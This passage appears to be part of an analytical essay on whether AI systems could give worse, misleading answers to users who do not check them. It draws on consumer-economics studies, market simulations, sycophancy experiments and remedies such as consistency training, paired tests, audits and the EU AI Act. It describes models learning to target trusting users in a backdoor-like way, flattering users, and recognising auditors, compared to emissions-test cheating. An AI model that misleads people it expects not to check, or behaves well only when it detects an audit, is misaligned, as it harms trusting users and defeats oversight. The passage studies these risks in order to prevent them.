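When banks compete, the maintenance fee falls until profits disappear, but the overdraft fee stays the same. Customers choose a bank by the costs they expect, and naive customers don't expect the extra overdrafts. A bank that cut its overdraft fee would give up income that its rivals could use to offer a more attractive account. In the example where everyone gets the same offer, competing banks pay each customer 40 cents to open an account and recover the money from naive customers' mistakes.

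Separate offers then hurt both groups, because naive customers face a higher fee and careful customers lose the subsidy. Careful customers lose only 2 cents each, while naive customers lose $1.62, so careful customers have little reason of their own to object.

Heidhues and Kőszegi also find cases in which separating naive customers from careful ones does no overall harm. In one, a car dealer offers useless extras, such as unneeded rust proofing, to people who have come to buy a car. Careful customers decline the extras, so the dealer offers the most profitable package whether or not it knows who is naive, and discrimination leaves total welfare unchanged.

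In another case, discriminating between careful and naive customers can raise total welfare. Suppose a phone company includes few minutes in its plans and charges a lot for extra ones. Careful customers give up useful calls to stay within the limit, while naive customers make those calls and get an unexpected bill. A company that could tell the groups apart perfectly would let careful customers call as much as they liked. Nobody would give up a useful call, so total welfare would be as high as possible, though naive customers would still get the unexpected bill. This result requires very good information, and with imperfect information, discrimination often lowers welfare here too.

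Naive customers can even be better off in some markets when competing firms separate them from other customers, because they no longer share the discount that their mistakes pay for. That requires the hidden charge to rise only modestly when the firm learns who is naive, but in the bank example it rises tenfold. Heidhues and Kőszegi find no case, among the main ones they analyze, in which discrimination helps some people without hurting anyone.

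The more favorable cases may not apply to AI. An unexpected phone bill moves money from the customer to the company, so total welfare, the usual test in economics, does not change. A wrong answer about a drug may save a developer a fraction of a cent and put the user in the hospital, and nearly all of that harm would count as a loss in total welfare.

### How sellers judge what a customer knows

Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of naïveté-based discrimination. They cite findings that lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated groups, and that credit card companies sent less educated people offers with low introductory rates and high late fees. They also suggest that the complexity of the words in a person's e-mails could reveal naïveté, a cue that a chatbot has in every conversation.

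Field experiments provide cleaner evidence because researchers can change what a seller believes about a customer while keeping everything else the same. Many involve credence goods, goods and services whose quality buyers often can't judge even after buying them. Few car owners, for example, know whether their brakes needed replacing. An AI answer is also a credence good for anyone who can't check it.

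*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment in which five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens. On each route, one passenger named the destination in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that he didn't know the city. A third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know Greek taxi fares either. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an earlier account based on 174 rides, explains that the three went to the taxi stand a minute or two apart, carrying hidden GPS recorders that let the researchers calculate the correct fare for the distance driven.

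Drivers took both kinds of stranger on detours about twice as long as those of the apparent locals. They overcharged about one in five of the English speakers and about one in twenty of the Greek speakers. The Greek who didn't know the city got the long route but usually paid the correct fare for it, because fares are the same all over Greece and he could be expected to know them. Drivers tended to cheat each passenger on whatever that passenger seemed unable to check. The locals' knowledge didn't protect the foreigners, because a driver could tell them apart after a sentence or two.

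Most drivers were honest, even with foreigners, so a seller with both the opportunity and a clear cue won't necessarily cheat. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (2013), the published version, found no effect of a passenger's apparent income on cheating, although the earlier account, with half as many rides, had reported more cheating of passengers who looked rich.

A customer may also know enough to check but have little reason to. In another taxi experiment, by the economist Sutter and his co-authors, some passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse them. Those passengers were about 13 percent more likely to pay too much. This cue is close to the one that matters for AI because it is about whether customers will bother to check, not how much they know.

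Sellers also rely on stereotypes. *Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2013) studied the prices that car repair shops quoted to callers. Shops quoted women higher prices than men when callers seemed not to know the going rate, but not when callers mentioned a price they expected to pay. But shops quoted more to callers who named a higher price.

Balafoutas advises customers to seem informed, for example by using technical terms at the garage or mentioning an invented doctor in the family. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) had undercover customers take computers with a planted fault to German repair shops. Customers who passed on a diagnosis they had found online paid more on average than those who offered none. Unlike Athenians who know the way to their hotel, a layperson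 with an online diagnosis is often wrong, and the shop may infer from the mistake that the customer knows little and how large a bill they are ready to accept.

Checking the seller worked better than posing as an expert. Kerschbamer and colleagues found that online ratings helped customers identify shops that did good work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out suspicious reviews. This is encouraging because reviewers usually can't judge the repair either. But ratings protect a careless customer only if they reflect how the shop treats people like that customer. For example, a tourist in Athens would learn little from a local's good review of a taxi driver who cheats only foreigners.

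Competition may also help more than the bank example suggests. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market* uses data from the German Automobile Association's nationwide check of garages and finds that stronger competition lowers a garage's incentive to defraud customers. Garage customers at least see the whole bill and can try another garage next time, whereas naive bank customers choose an account without expecting the charges that will cost them most.

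## Competition between AI providers, and users with AI assistants of their own

Customers of a bad garage can try another one next time, and people can leave an AI assistant even more easily. Whether this keeps AI providers honest depends on people recognizing a better assistant when they try one. Mathematical proofs show that competition can protect people well if they can do this, but an experiment with people gives some reason to doubt that they can. Two simulations use language models as buyers to explore what happens when an AI assistant does the checking.

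### How competing biases can cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who can consult several AI models, each built by a company with its own interests. In one example, a doctor is choosing between drugs, and each model favors treatments that help the patient but also drugs made by its sponsor. No model fully shares the doctor's goals, but their biases can cancel out because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another.

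Let u(a, y) measure how good action a is for the user when the facts are y, and let U₁ to U_k measure the same for the k providers. The condition is that, for some weights w that are never negative,

u(a, y) ≈ w₁ × U₁(a, y) + … + w_k × U_k(a, y) + constant.

Combining the scores of competing AI models can cancel biases that favor different outcomes, but not a bias that all the providers share. Suppose two models each score a treatment by the patient's health, plus 0.5 if it is their sponsor's drug. Their average score is health plus 0.25 for either drug, so only health affects how the two drugs rank. But prescribing no drug earns neither bonus, so every weighted sum of the scores is biased toward prescribing one, even when the patient would do better without it.

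Collina and colleagues study Nash equilibria, where no provider could do better by changing only its own model. They prove that if a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best action, she does just as well in every equilibrium between the biased models. Under further conditions on the available information, nearly the same holds for a user who sometimes picks a slightly worse action by chance. A user who tries all the models and then sticks with the best one does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model, even without those further conditions.

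These theorems hold whenever their assumptions do, but they assume a lot about users. In the first two, the user knows how each model responds and draws correct conclusions from its answers. Even the user who chooses imperfectly makes mistakes only in the final choice. In the third, the user knows how well she would do on average with each model. Ruth, who never opens a source, has no way to work that out.

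The team also tested the condition on the biases. In one test, a language model with a particular prompt stood in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and up to 100 rewordings of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned AI systems. A weighted mix of these systems matched the "person" much better than the best single system did. Tests with real people's answers to opinion polls had similar results. These results support the idea that different biases can offset one another, but the tests didn't include companies competing for customers.

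### How personalization can help

In the follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina and colleagues consider many users who want different things. They compare providers who can tailor a model to each user with providers who must offer everyone the same one. Tailoring helps in this setting, although it was the danger in the earlier models.

The condition now has two parts. Each provider's interests have to split into separate pieces for each user, and each user's interests have to be a weighted sum of the pieces that concern that user:

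U_j ≈ Σ λ_ji × F_ji + constant, summed over users i,

u_i ≈ Σ w_ji × F_ji + constant, summed over providers j.

Here F_ji is what provider j gains from user i's action, and λ_ji is the nonnegative weight the provider gives that user.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ruth would do better with an ideal model, one that served only her interests and used only information that all the providers have. Any provider could offer her that model. She would switch to it, and nothing would change for Tomas, who never sees Ruth's version. In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by making this offer, so F can't rise for any of them when Ruth switches. But Ruth's utility is a weighted sum of the providers' F values, so it can't rise either, which contradicts the assumption that she would do better with the ideal model.

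Because the two equations are only approximate, Ruth may fall short of the ideal by up to

2ε_U + 2ε_P × Σ (w_ji / λ_ji),

where ε_U and ε_P are the largest errors in the equations for users and providers. The sum is large when λ is small, so the guarantee is weakest for users whom providers hardly care about.

The paper also proves that the same condition isn't enough when each provider has only one public model. Suppose that Ruth and Tomas each get 1 from acting on the right answer to a question and 0.1 from playing safe. Provider A gains 0.25 if Ruth acts on the right answer and 0.75 if Tomas plays safe, and provider B gains the same amounts with the users swapped. A public model that gives one user the answer gives it to both. Each provider would gain 0.25 if the answer were revealed but gains 0.75 if neither user learns it and both play safe, so neither provider reveals it. With personalized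 models, A gives Ruth the answer and B gives it to Tomas, and each provider gains 0.25.

Personalization also protects existing users when someone new arrives. In another of the paper's examples, a provider with one public model wants a newcomer to play safe, so it stops informing any users, and the existing user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. A public model can still serve everyone well if each provider's interests are a weighted sum of users' interests and the provider can reveal everything it knows. The team tested this stricter condition on interests and the weaker one on opinion polls, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The stricter condition fit less well, with errors about 40 percent larger.

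### When users can't recognize a better offer

The proof depends on Ruth switching to the ideal model. If she couldn't tell it was better, offering it wouldn't win her over, and providers would have no reason to offer it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but a made-up example shows what could go wrong. Suppose that making a model honest costs a provider 10 per user and that winning a user brings in 100. Tomas would notice the improvement 80 percent of the time and Ruth 5 percent. If both must get the same model, honesty costs 20 and brings in 85 on average, so the provider makes the model honest. If the provider can personalize, honesty toward Ruth costs 10 and brings in only 5 on average, so the provider gives an honest model only to Tomas.

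Personalization therefore helps people who can judge what a provider offers them, but it can remove the protection that their judgment gives everyone else. The theorem and the earlier models have different results for personalization because they are based on different assumptions about users.

*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) similarly assumes that each user chooses at random among the providers whose predictions are right for that user. With two providers, each wins all the users for whom it alone is right and half of those for whom both are right. If a rival is right for 80 percent of users, a provider that copies it wins 40 percent of the market. A provider that is right for only 70 percent, including the 20 percent the rival gets wrong, wins 45 percent, and every user then has an accurate provider. In the paper's experiments, a few competing firms were enough to serve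 users as well as possible. But if people can't tell which predictions are right and choose at random among all providers, their choices don't reward accuracy.

### Flattery and people who underestimate it

AI providers seem to share a bias toward flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies opening messages in which a user described a decision and which way they were leaning. Every model, on average, raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no clear trend since 2024. If all providers benefit from flattery, competition won't cancel it out.

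People can protect themselves by discounting flattery, even if they don't check anything. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, two users lean in opposite directions, and an AI system shades its advice toward each user's leaning by an amount β. Each user expects shading of β̂ and subtracts it. The gap between the users' decisions then changes by

w × [2 × (β − β̂) − Δ],

where Δ is the gap before they get advice and w is the weight they give to the advice. Suppose that Δ is 2, w is 0.5 and β is 0.6. If both users expect this much flattery, they recover the honest advice underneath and the gap shrinks from 2 to 1. If they expect none, it shrinks only to 1.6. Advice drives them further apart only if they underestimate the flattery by more than half of the original gap.

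To test how advice affects decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 American adults each make 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot supported the participant's leaning in 62 percent of the points it raised, and the more flattering one did so in 77 percent.

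The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about the same as when people decided alone, so flattery removed most of the benefit of advice. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had wrongly predicted that a flattering chatbot would push people apart.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.07 among the rest. This difference would fit the model if less experienced users underestimate flattery. But the experiment didn't measure how much flattery people expected, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A discount for flattery learned from ordinary use is also too small when a system flatters someone more than usual, which a personalized system could do to the users least likely to notice.

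The experiment also suggests that people may misjudge advice, and people who feel sure of a decision have little reason to look for a better adviser. On decisions without a correct answer, the more flattering chatbot raised people's confidence by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary one. On questions with a correct answer, it raised confidence by at least as much as the ordinary chatbot but reduced errors by somewhat less, although the difference in errors could be due to chance.

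Participants did not prefer the extra flattery. On five-point scales, they rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. About 65 percent overall wanted the same chatbot again, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering one. This is evidence against the idea that customers will push companies toward ever more flattery, but a provider would hardly notice a loss that small. The baseline chatbot also already flattered people, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would choose one that didn't.

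Other evidence points the other way. Users in Sharma and colleagues' data gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, and people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which an AI system that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust. None of these results shows which product people return to over several months, which matters more to a company than a single rating.

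### When an AI assistant reads the contract

If people can't judge quality themselves, an AI assistant might do it for them. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car rental market in which language models play 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each seller charges about $70 a day for a car that costs it $80 to provide, and makes up the difference with two fees. The first, up to $15, is for returning the car without enough fuel, and only the renter can avoid it. The second, up to $12, is for an optional extra that the seller preselects and an assistant can cancel online.

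Huang and Xiao ran each market with and without assistants, and with sellers who could and couldn't adapt, using the same random events each time. In the runs with assistants, half of the renters had one, and sellers never learned which half. Sellers who could adapt could change their rates and fees, bury charges deeper in the contract, or make cancellation harder.

The simulated renters read the fine print on 82.5 percent of days, far more often than real people do, but without help they canceled the extra in time on only 36 percent of rentals. Assistants that could cancel it themselves raised that share to 97 percent. Assistants that could only advise raised it to 93 percent, because the renters usually followed a specific plan.

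Across 30 simulated markets, assistants that could cancel saved their users $13.70 per day if sellers didn't adapt and $8.70 if they did. About $5 of the $8.70 came from lower bills. The rest came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for taxis. Sellers cut their fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40, which recovered about 55 percent of their lost fee income.

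Renters without an assistant paid about $0.40 more per day, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. They paid the higher rate too, but they benefited from the lower fees. A seller who can't tell who has an assistant has to cut a fee for everyone or for no one. Huang and Xiao had expected an increase of $3.60, based on a version of the market in which everyone followed fixed rules.

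The effect on renters without assistants varied with how the sellers behaved.

| Version of the market | Fees they paid per day before assistants arrived | Change in their daily spending |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows fixed rules | $12.70 | +$3.60 (± 0.34) |
| Main simulation | $12.70 | +$0.38 (± 0.94) |
| Another language model in every role | $2 to $6 | −$4.70 (± 2.0) |
| Another language model as the sellers only | $2 to $6 | −$2.70 (± 6.2) |
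| A pricing tool sets the fees | $2 to $6 | −$2.60 (± 4.6) |

Only the burden in the first row and the saving in the third are clearly different from zero. Across all seven versions that Huang and Xiao tried, renters without assistants tended to do worse where sellers relied more on fees. With so few versions, the pattern is only suggestive. In the last row, where sellers knew that a pricing tool would set their fees, the share of offers with no fees rose from 19 to 89 percent.

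These amounts aren't forecasts for real renters, who read much less and may be better at booking a car. Huang and Xiao cite a field experiment with people in which a shopping tool that showed the full price eliminated most of the overcharging its users would otherwise face. That experiment couldn't show what happens to people without the tool once sellers adapt.

### The mistakes an assistant still makes

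A more accurate assistant doesn't always get its user a better deal, because sellers can adapt to the mistakes it still makes. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) compares two AI buyers in a simulation with two subscription sellers. Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to describe the same charges, from a plain statement to one that requires converting units. One buyer writes formulas for the total payments, and a calculator evaluates them. The other receives the correct totals and makes the final comparison itself.

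On a fixed set of offers, the buyer with the calculator chose the best option 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the buyer with correct totals. Ning then worked out which combinations of offers would leave neither seller with a reason to change. In the worst of these combinations for the buyer, the buyer with the calculator gained 33 units and the buyer with correct totals gained 53.

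The calculator did its arithmetic correctly, but the language model sometimes left a charge out of the formula. Sellers could profit from these omissions. When the rival charged a markup of 4 and reordered its contract's clauses, a seller with the same markup earned 28 by reordering its own clauses and 18 by stating them plainly. When the totals were correct, sellers did best with no markup in the cases Ning examined. The advantage of correct totals was 20 units, but this estimate is uncertain. It ranged from −13 to 34 when Ning recalculated the sellers' choices on resampled data.

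Ning also tested a buyer that reasoned at length about 23 percent of the time, at random, and briefly otherwise. It did worse than a buyer that always reasoned a medium amount, even though sellers couldn't predict when it would be careful. Random spot checks looked more promising in Bashir and colleagues' model because a user who found a problem left for good. In Ning's market, the seller loses only that sale, so occasional careful decisions do less to deter the seller.

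Every buyer in Ning's market has AI help, so the simulation can't show directly what happens to people without it. But if sellers complicate their contracts to exploit an assistant's mistakes, people who read the same contracts unaided face the added complexity too.

### When delegated checking protects other people

Suppose sellers just break even and every customer pays a $10 fee. Then half the customers get assistants that avoid it. If sellers keep the fee and raise the basic price by $5 to make up the loss, customers with assistants save $5, and the others, who alone still pay the fee, pay $5 more. If sellers instead drop the fee and raise the basic price by $10, everyone pays the same total as before. Huang and Xiao's main simulation falls between these two cases.

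In the second case, once the fee is gone, assistants no longer save their users money by avoiding it. Some users may then give up their assistants, and the fee could return. The same free riding drives the cycles in the models of trust. People would have a reason to keep assistants that are also useful for other things, such as making sure that a booking goes through.

An assistant that finds an error in an AI answer helps Ruth only if it reports the error, as Tomas does, or moves its owner to another provider. The assistant also has to act in its owner's interest. In Huang and Xiao's market, it has no stake in the sellers' income. An assistant supplied by a company that sells products or answers might have such a stake, and Ruth would then be relying on one more system that she doesn't check.

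Users with assistants protect other users most when providers can't tell who has an assistant. Sellers already have ways to detect or obstruct automated buyers, such as the tests that websites use to block bots. When sellers in Huang and Xiao's simulation accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with assistants canceled in time on at most 13 percent of rentals. A provider could also detect which users have assistants and treat them differently. With the payoffs from Bashir and colleagues' model, a system that treats all users alike does best by being honest if 30 percent of them have assistants that check every answer and leave after a bad one. If the system can recognize those assistants, it does best by being honest with that 30 percent and misleading the other 70.

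## Protections for users who do not check

Since a developer may be able to recognize users whose assistants check for them, a protection for users who do not check has to work even if nobody checks their answers. For a system to treat vigilant and trusting users differently, a cue must separate them, training must link that cue to reward, the difference must go unnoticed, and the developer must keep the gain. Preventing any one of these could stop the unequal treatment, though each known method leaves gaps.

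### Cutting the link between cues and reward

A model can't target individual raters without information about them. If a randomly chosen rater judged each conversation in the example with 2 percent gameable users, encouraging a harmful habit would receive an average rating of 3.12 and honest advice 8.88, whoever the user was. The cue would still be present, but it would no longer predict the rating.

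Outside raters may miss the same errors that users miss, as the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did. They also see the user's cues in the conversation, and a rater who sees that a user badly wants encouragement may reward encouraging responses on the user's behalf.

A developer can also keep stored profiles out of the training data while still letting the assistant use them in conversation. This helps most when the remaining cues are weak. In an earlier example, two independent cues were strong enough to use together but too weak alone. If one of them is in the profile and the developer removes it from the training data, training no longer rewards misleading users based on the other. But Williams and colleagues' models learned to target users from their messages alone, so removing profiles isn't enough when the messages reveal which users to target.

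Williams and colleagues compare learned targeting to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. They warn that users could accidentally create one by rewarding harmful answers that the model then gives only to people with their profile. They expect the problem to get worse if developers train a separate add-on for each user.

### Hiding irrelevant details from the model

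Another approach edits the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first use software to find statements about the user's age, religion, education and similar traits. A language model then judges whether the answer depends on each detail. If it doesn't, the system removes the detail before answering. An optional last step adapts the answer's tone to the user, and the system discards the adapted version if its meaning has changed.

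They tested the first two steps on three open models with 18 user identities. They measured bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean for all 18, and the two steps reduced it by 77 percent on average. Instructing the models to ignore the user's identity worked less reliably, and on a test of harmful requests it increased the bias by 32 percent.

The gaps were small to begin with, under one percentage point in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The method also removes only traits that people state. It would remove Alexei's village from his message but leave his broken English, and it would do nothing about a long history of never asking for a source.

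Llama 3.3 70B hadn't lost the knowledge when it gave some users worse answers, so a repair looks feasible. The accuracy of its answers varied by up to 3.8 points with the user's identity, but researchers could use its internal state to tell true answers from false ones with 86 to 87 percent accuracy whoever the user was.

### Training for equal answers

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond in the same way to two versions of a request that differ only in something irrelevant. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two methods in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In the first, the model answered a plain question, and they then trained it to give the same answer when the question came with a remark such as "I like answer A". The second method matched the model's internal activity across the two versions instead of its words. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash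 less likely to agree with wrong suggestions, and the first did so without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge.

A developer could build similar pairs from "Just give me the answer" and "I'll be checking your sources". Such pairs are easy to produce because nobody has to know the right answer to train on them. But if the plain question gets a wrong answer, the model learns to give that answer to everyone.

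In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of consistency training on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong hint, but correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A model trained this way might also dismiss Tomas when he is right about the dolphins.

The training also worked best when the hint came before the answer options, as it did in the training examples. One version of the training made Llama 3.1 8B follow wrong hints 82 percent less often when they came before the options, but only 17 percent less often when they came after. The hints compared had been about equally persuasive before training. Cues about whether a user checks can appear anywhere, from a stored profile to the tone of the tenth message.

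The training made the models rely less on hints, but the components that had carried hints to the answer were still active. Resetting them corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors caused by hints, while resetting random components corrected at most 12 percent. Later training could therefore conceivably bring the reliance on hints back.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to the problem of conditional treatment by comparing the quality of the answers different people get. They wrote about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they mentioned a woman or a man, or a Black or a white person. Ordinary training with a reward model made a small language model more helpful but widened the differences within pairs, partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the request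 mentioned a man or a white person. Anonymous raters therefore can't guarantee equal treatment, because the reward model built from their ratings may still respond to cues about the user.

Their most successful remedy penalizes the square of

average of r(x, y) − average of r(x, τ(y′)).

Here x is a request that mentions, for example, a woman, y stands for the model's answers to it, and y′ stands for its answers to the version that mentions a man. The function τ changes "he" to "she" and so on, and r is the reward model's score. Scoring both sets of answers under the same request x removes the effect of any general preference the reward model has for one version of the request, leaving only the difference between the answers. The training also applies the same penalty with the two versions swapped.

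With this penalty, the model became about as helpful as it did under ordinary training, and the language models used as judges rated its answers as more equal. But every remedy Demir and colleagues tried only slowed the growth of the differences. The differences were smallest at the start, when the model wasn't very helpful to anyone.

None of these three experiments on consistency used cues about whether a user checks. A developer can train on the cues it thinks of, but it is unlikely to think of one like a red armband.

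### What happens to useful personalization

These methods would do harm if they made a model ignore facts that matter. A question about a drug dose needs a different answer for a 74-year-old than for a 34-year-old. To avoid this harm, Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs into those that call for the same answer, those that call for different answers, and those where either is acceptable. When they applied the penalty only to the first group, the quality of answers in the second group did not decline.

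Models can also adapt style separately from content. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) introduces training pairs in which two replies have the same content, but only one matches the user's dialect. Training one open model on these pairs brought its replies closer to the user's dialect. It did not detectably increase dialect in replies to people who wrote standard English, and it did not make the model worse at following instructions.

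Ruth could therefore keep a friendly tone, short answers and an assistant that remembers her allergies. The main harm from these protections would probably come from mistakes about which details matter. Dropping a relevant medical fact can be far more dangerous than keeping an irrelevant one, so a cautious developer would remove details from trivia questions and leave them in health questions.

### Paired tests

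Whatever training method a developer uses, the results still need to be tested. In a paired test, like those described earlier, a system receives the same request twice and only the apparent user changes, ideally through a single sentence about whether that person verifies answers. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

A fairly small number of pairs can be informative. Suppose graders find a clear difference in quality in six pairs, and the trusting user gets the worse answer in all six. If the user's description made no difference, the same type of user would get the worse answer in all six only about 3 percent of the time.

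The kind of question a test uses matters as much as the number of questions. One training method that Demir and colleagues tried did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse when the model wrote freely. The model had learned to keep its final choice steady while inserting remarks about race or gender into its answers. Tests for conditional treatment therefore need open-ended tasks, in which a system can leave out a warning or skip a step.

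Training can also treat users' dialects unequally in ways that are hard to detect by testing the finished model's answers. *Answering in the User's Variety* reports that chat models tend to reply in standard English whatever the user's dialect. But after the researchers adjusted for how likely each reply was before one common stage of training, they found that this stage favored matching British and Australian spelling more than matching African American English or Singlish (the English of Singapore) in 10 families of open models.

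Testing many cues can produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 harmless cues and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each, about five will look suspicious by chance. The auditor would need to repeat those tests with new questions before accusing anyone.

### Samples of real conversations

Invented users may not show the cues that trigger the behavior, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Real conversations avoid both problems, but reviewers have to read enough of them. If a group accounts for a share s of conversations, the probability that a random sample of n includes at least one from that group is

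1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

For a 2 percent group, 148 conversations fall just short of a 95 percent chance, and 149 reach it, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is 0.049.

| Share of conversations from the group | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 in 300 | 898 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The third row is roughly the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in conversations with Claude. These figures assume independent conversations, so reviewers should take each one from a different user. A sample of 149 conversations from ten people could easily miss the group.

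A sample can include a member of the group and still miss the problem. If a system misleads the 2 percent group in only a tenth of their conversations, the required sample rises to 1,497. If reviewers also recognize only half of the misleading answers, it rises to 2,995. Even when reviewers find a bad answer, they can't tell from it alone whether anyone else would have got a better one.

The two methods work better together. A developer could take a suspicious conversation from the sample, replace the user's profile with someone else's, and run the request again. A better answer is evidence of conditional treatment, even if nobody would have guessed which detail in the profile caused the difference. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them real profiles with the names removed.

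An average score can hide poor results for a small group of users. Suppose a system answers 95 percent of questions correctly for most users but only 60 percent for the remaining 2 percent of users. Its overall accuracy is 94.3 percent, only 0.7 points below what most users get. On a test of 1,000 questions, that difference is about as large as the usual random variation, so the result would look normal.

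### Making checks cheaper, or making them for other people

In Bashir and colleagues' models, making monitoring easier improved safety more than moderately raising penalties did. An assistant could make checking easier by showing the exact sentence that supports a claim instead of linking to a long article. It could also state what the source doesn't establish. A note next to the answer Ruth received might read, "This study tested elephants in 2006. It does not compare them with other animals." She might notice the note without opening the source.

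Developers should offer help with checking answers to everyone, but the models Akpinar and colleagues tested gave more references to users described as skeptical. Easy checks can also reassure people wrongly if a quoted sentence is genuine but doesn't answer the question.

Many users won't do even a brief check of an AI system, so someone else has to check for them. Independent auditors can do this by using the product as ordinary customers do, at random times and with accounts that look like those of trusting users. A cleaner fish that cheats one client fish may lose another that is watching. Auditors would create a similar risk in private conversations, because the system couldn't tell whether a seemingly trusting user was an auditor.

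Audits fail if the AI system can recognize the auditors. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Someone auditing an AI system through an account with no history, or through a special connection for researchers, may similarly receive service that no trusting user gets. Audits might also lead people to check less themselves, as caps on credit card rates may have led customers to search less. A weak audit could therefore leave users worse off than no audit.

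Shared incident reports would let developers, regulators and researchers pool the few cases that people catch, but they would leave out people who never noticed a problem. In the earlier example with a cue, misled trusting users outnumber misled vigilant ones by 70 to 1, so for every report, there may be about 70 misled people who noticed nothing. If only one in ten of those who notice a problem reports it, the number is about 700. A database that only counts reports would therefore make such a system look safe. Reports would be more useful if they recorded what information the system had about the user, because investigators could then compare complaints from different kinds of people and start paired tests where the pattern looked odd.

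### How large a penalty has to be

Finding conditional treatment doesn't stop it if the developer still comes out ahead. Suppose that the practice earns a developer G per year and that investigators discover it with probability q in any given year. On average, the developer can continue for 1/q years before they do, so a fine F removes the incentive only if

F > G / q.

| Chance of discovery per year | Smallest fine that deters, in years of gain |
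|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 |
| 50 percent | 2 |
| 10 percent | 10 |
| 2 percent | 50 |

If the law caps fines, regulators may be unable to set one high enough to make up for a low chance of detection. In the earlier example, responding to a cue raised the developer's payoff from 3.50 to 3.65 per user on revenue of 4, a gain of about 3.7 percent of revenue. If the cap is 6 percent of annual turnover and the company sells nothing else, even the maximum fine deters the practice only if the chance of discovery is at least 62 percent a year. The company would also lose any customers who left after a scandal, but few may leave if most were treated well.

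The same trade-off applies to random audits. In that example, the developer gains an average of 0.35 for each person it misleads among those who show the cue. If auditors make up one in 10,000 of them, the developer has to lose about 3,500 per discovery to be deterred, which is what it earns from serving 1,000 users honestly. That is a small sum for a product with millions of users, so rare audits can be effective if auditors recognize when they are being misled and the authorities act on what they find.

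Very large fines also do more harm when an honest developer is fined by mistake, which can happen because an honest system will sometimes fail a paired test by chance. Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by imposing duties that are easy to verify. Investigators may find it very hard to prove that a system misleads trusting users, but they can quickly see whether a developer has run the required tests and kept the results. They will almost certainly detect a violation, so a modest fine is enough. The risk is that developers will run only the tests they expect to pass, which is a reason to let independent auditors choose some of the users and questions.

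### Low scrutiny under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act already bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion need not be intended, which matters because training can produce targeting that no one planned.

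Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list low scrutiny as a ground for protection, so it doesn't protect Ruth if she is a busy accountant who skips the sources. It could apply if a system misleads people over 80 because they seldom check its answers, since that vulnerability is connected with age. A cue like the red armbands would select a mixed group of people, and only some of them might qualify.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 tie this ban to the same three grounds, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines accept that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific social or economic situation, but they exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. The same reasoning would exclude a habit of not checking. According to the law firm Freshfields, one of the guidelines' examples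 of a banned practice is insurance pricing that exploits people's economic situation to charge those with lower incomes more.

Article 5(1)(a) may be more useful to Ruth, because it bans seriously harmful manipulation and deception whoever the victim is. Wiggin reports that the guidelines' examples include chatbots that exploit individual vulnerabilities to lead people into unhealthy habits or dangerous activities. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained closely resembles these examples.

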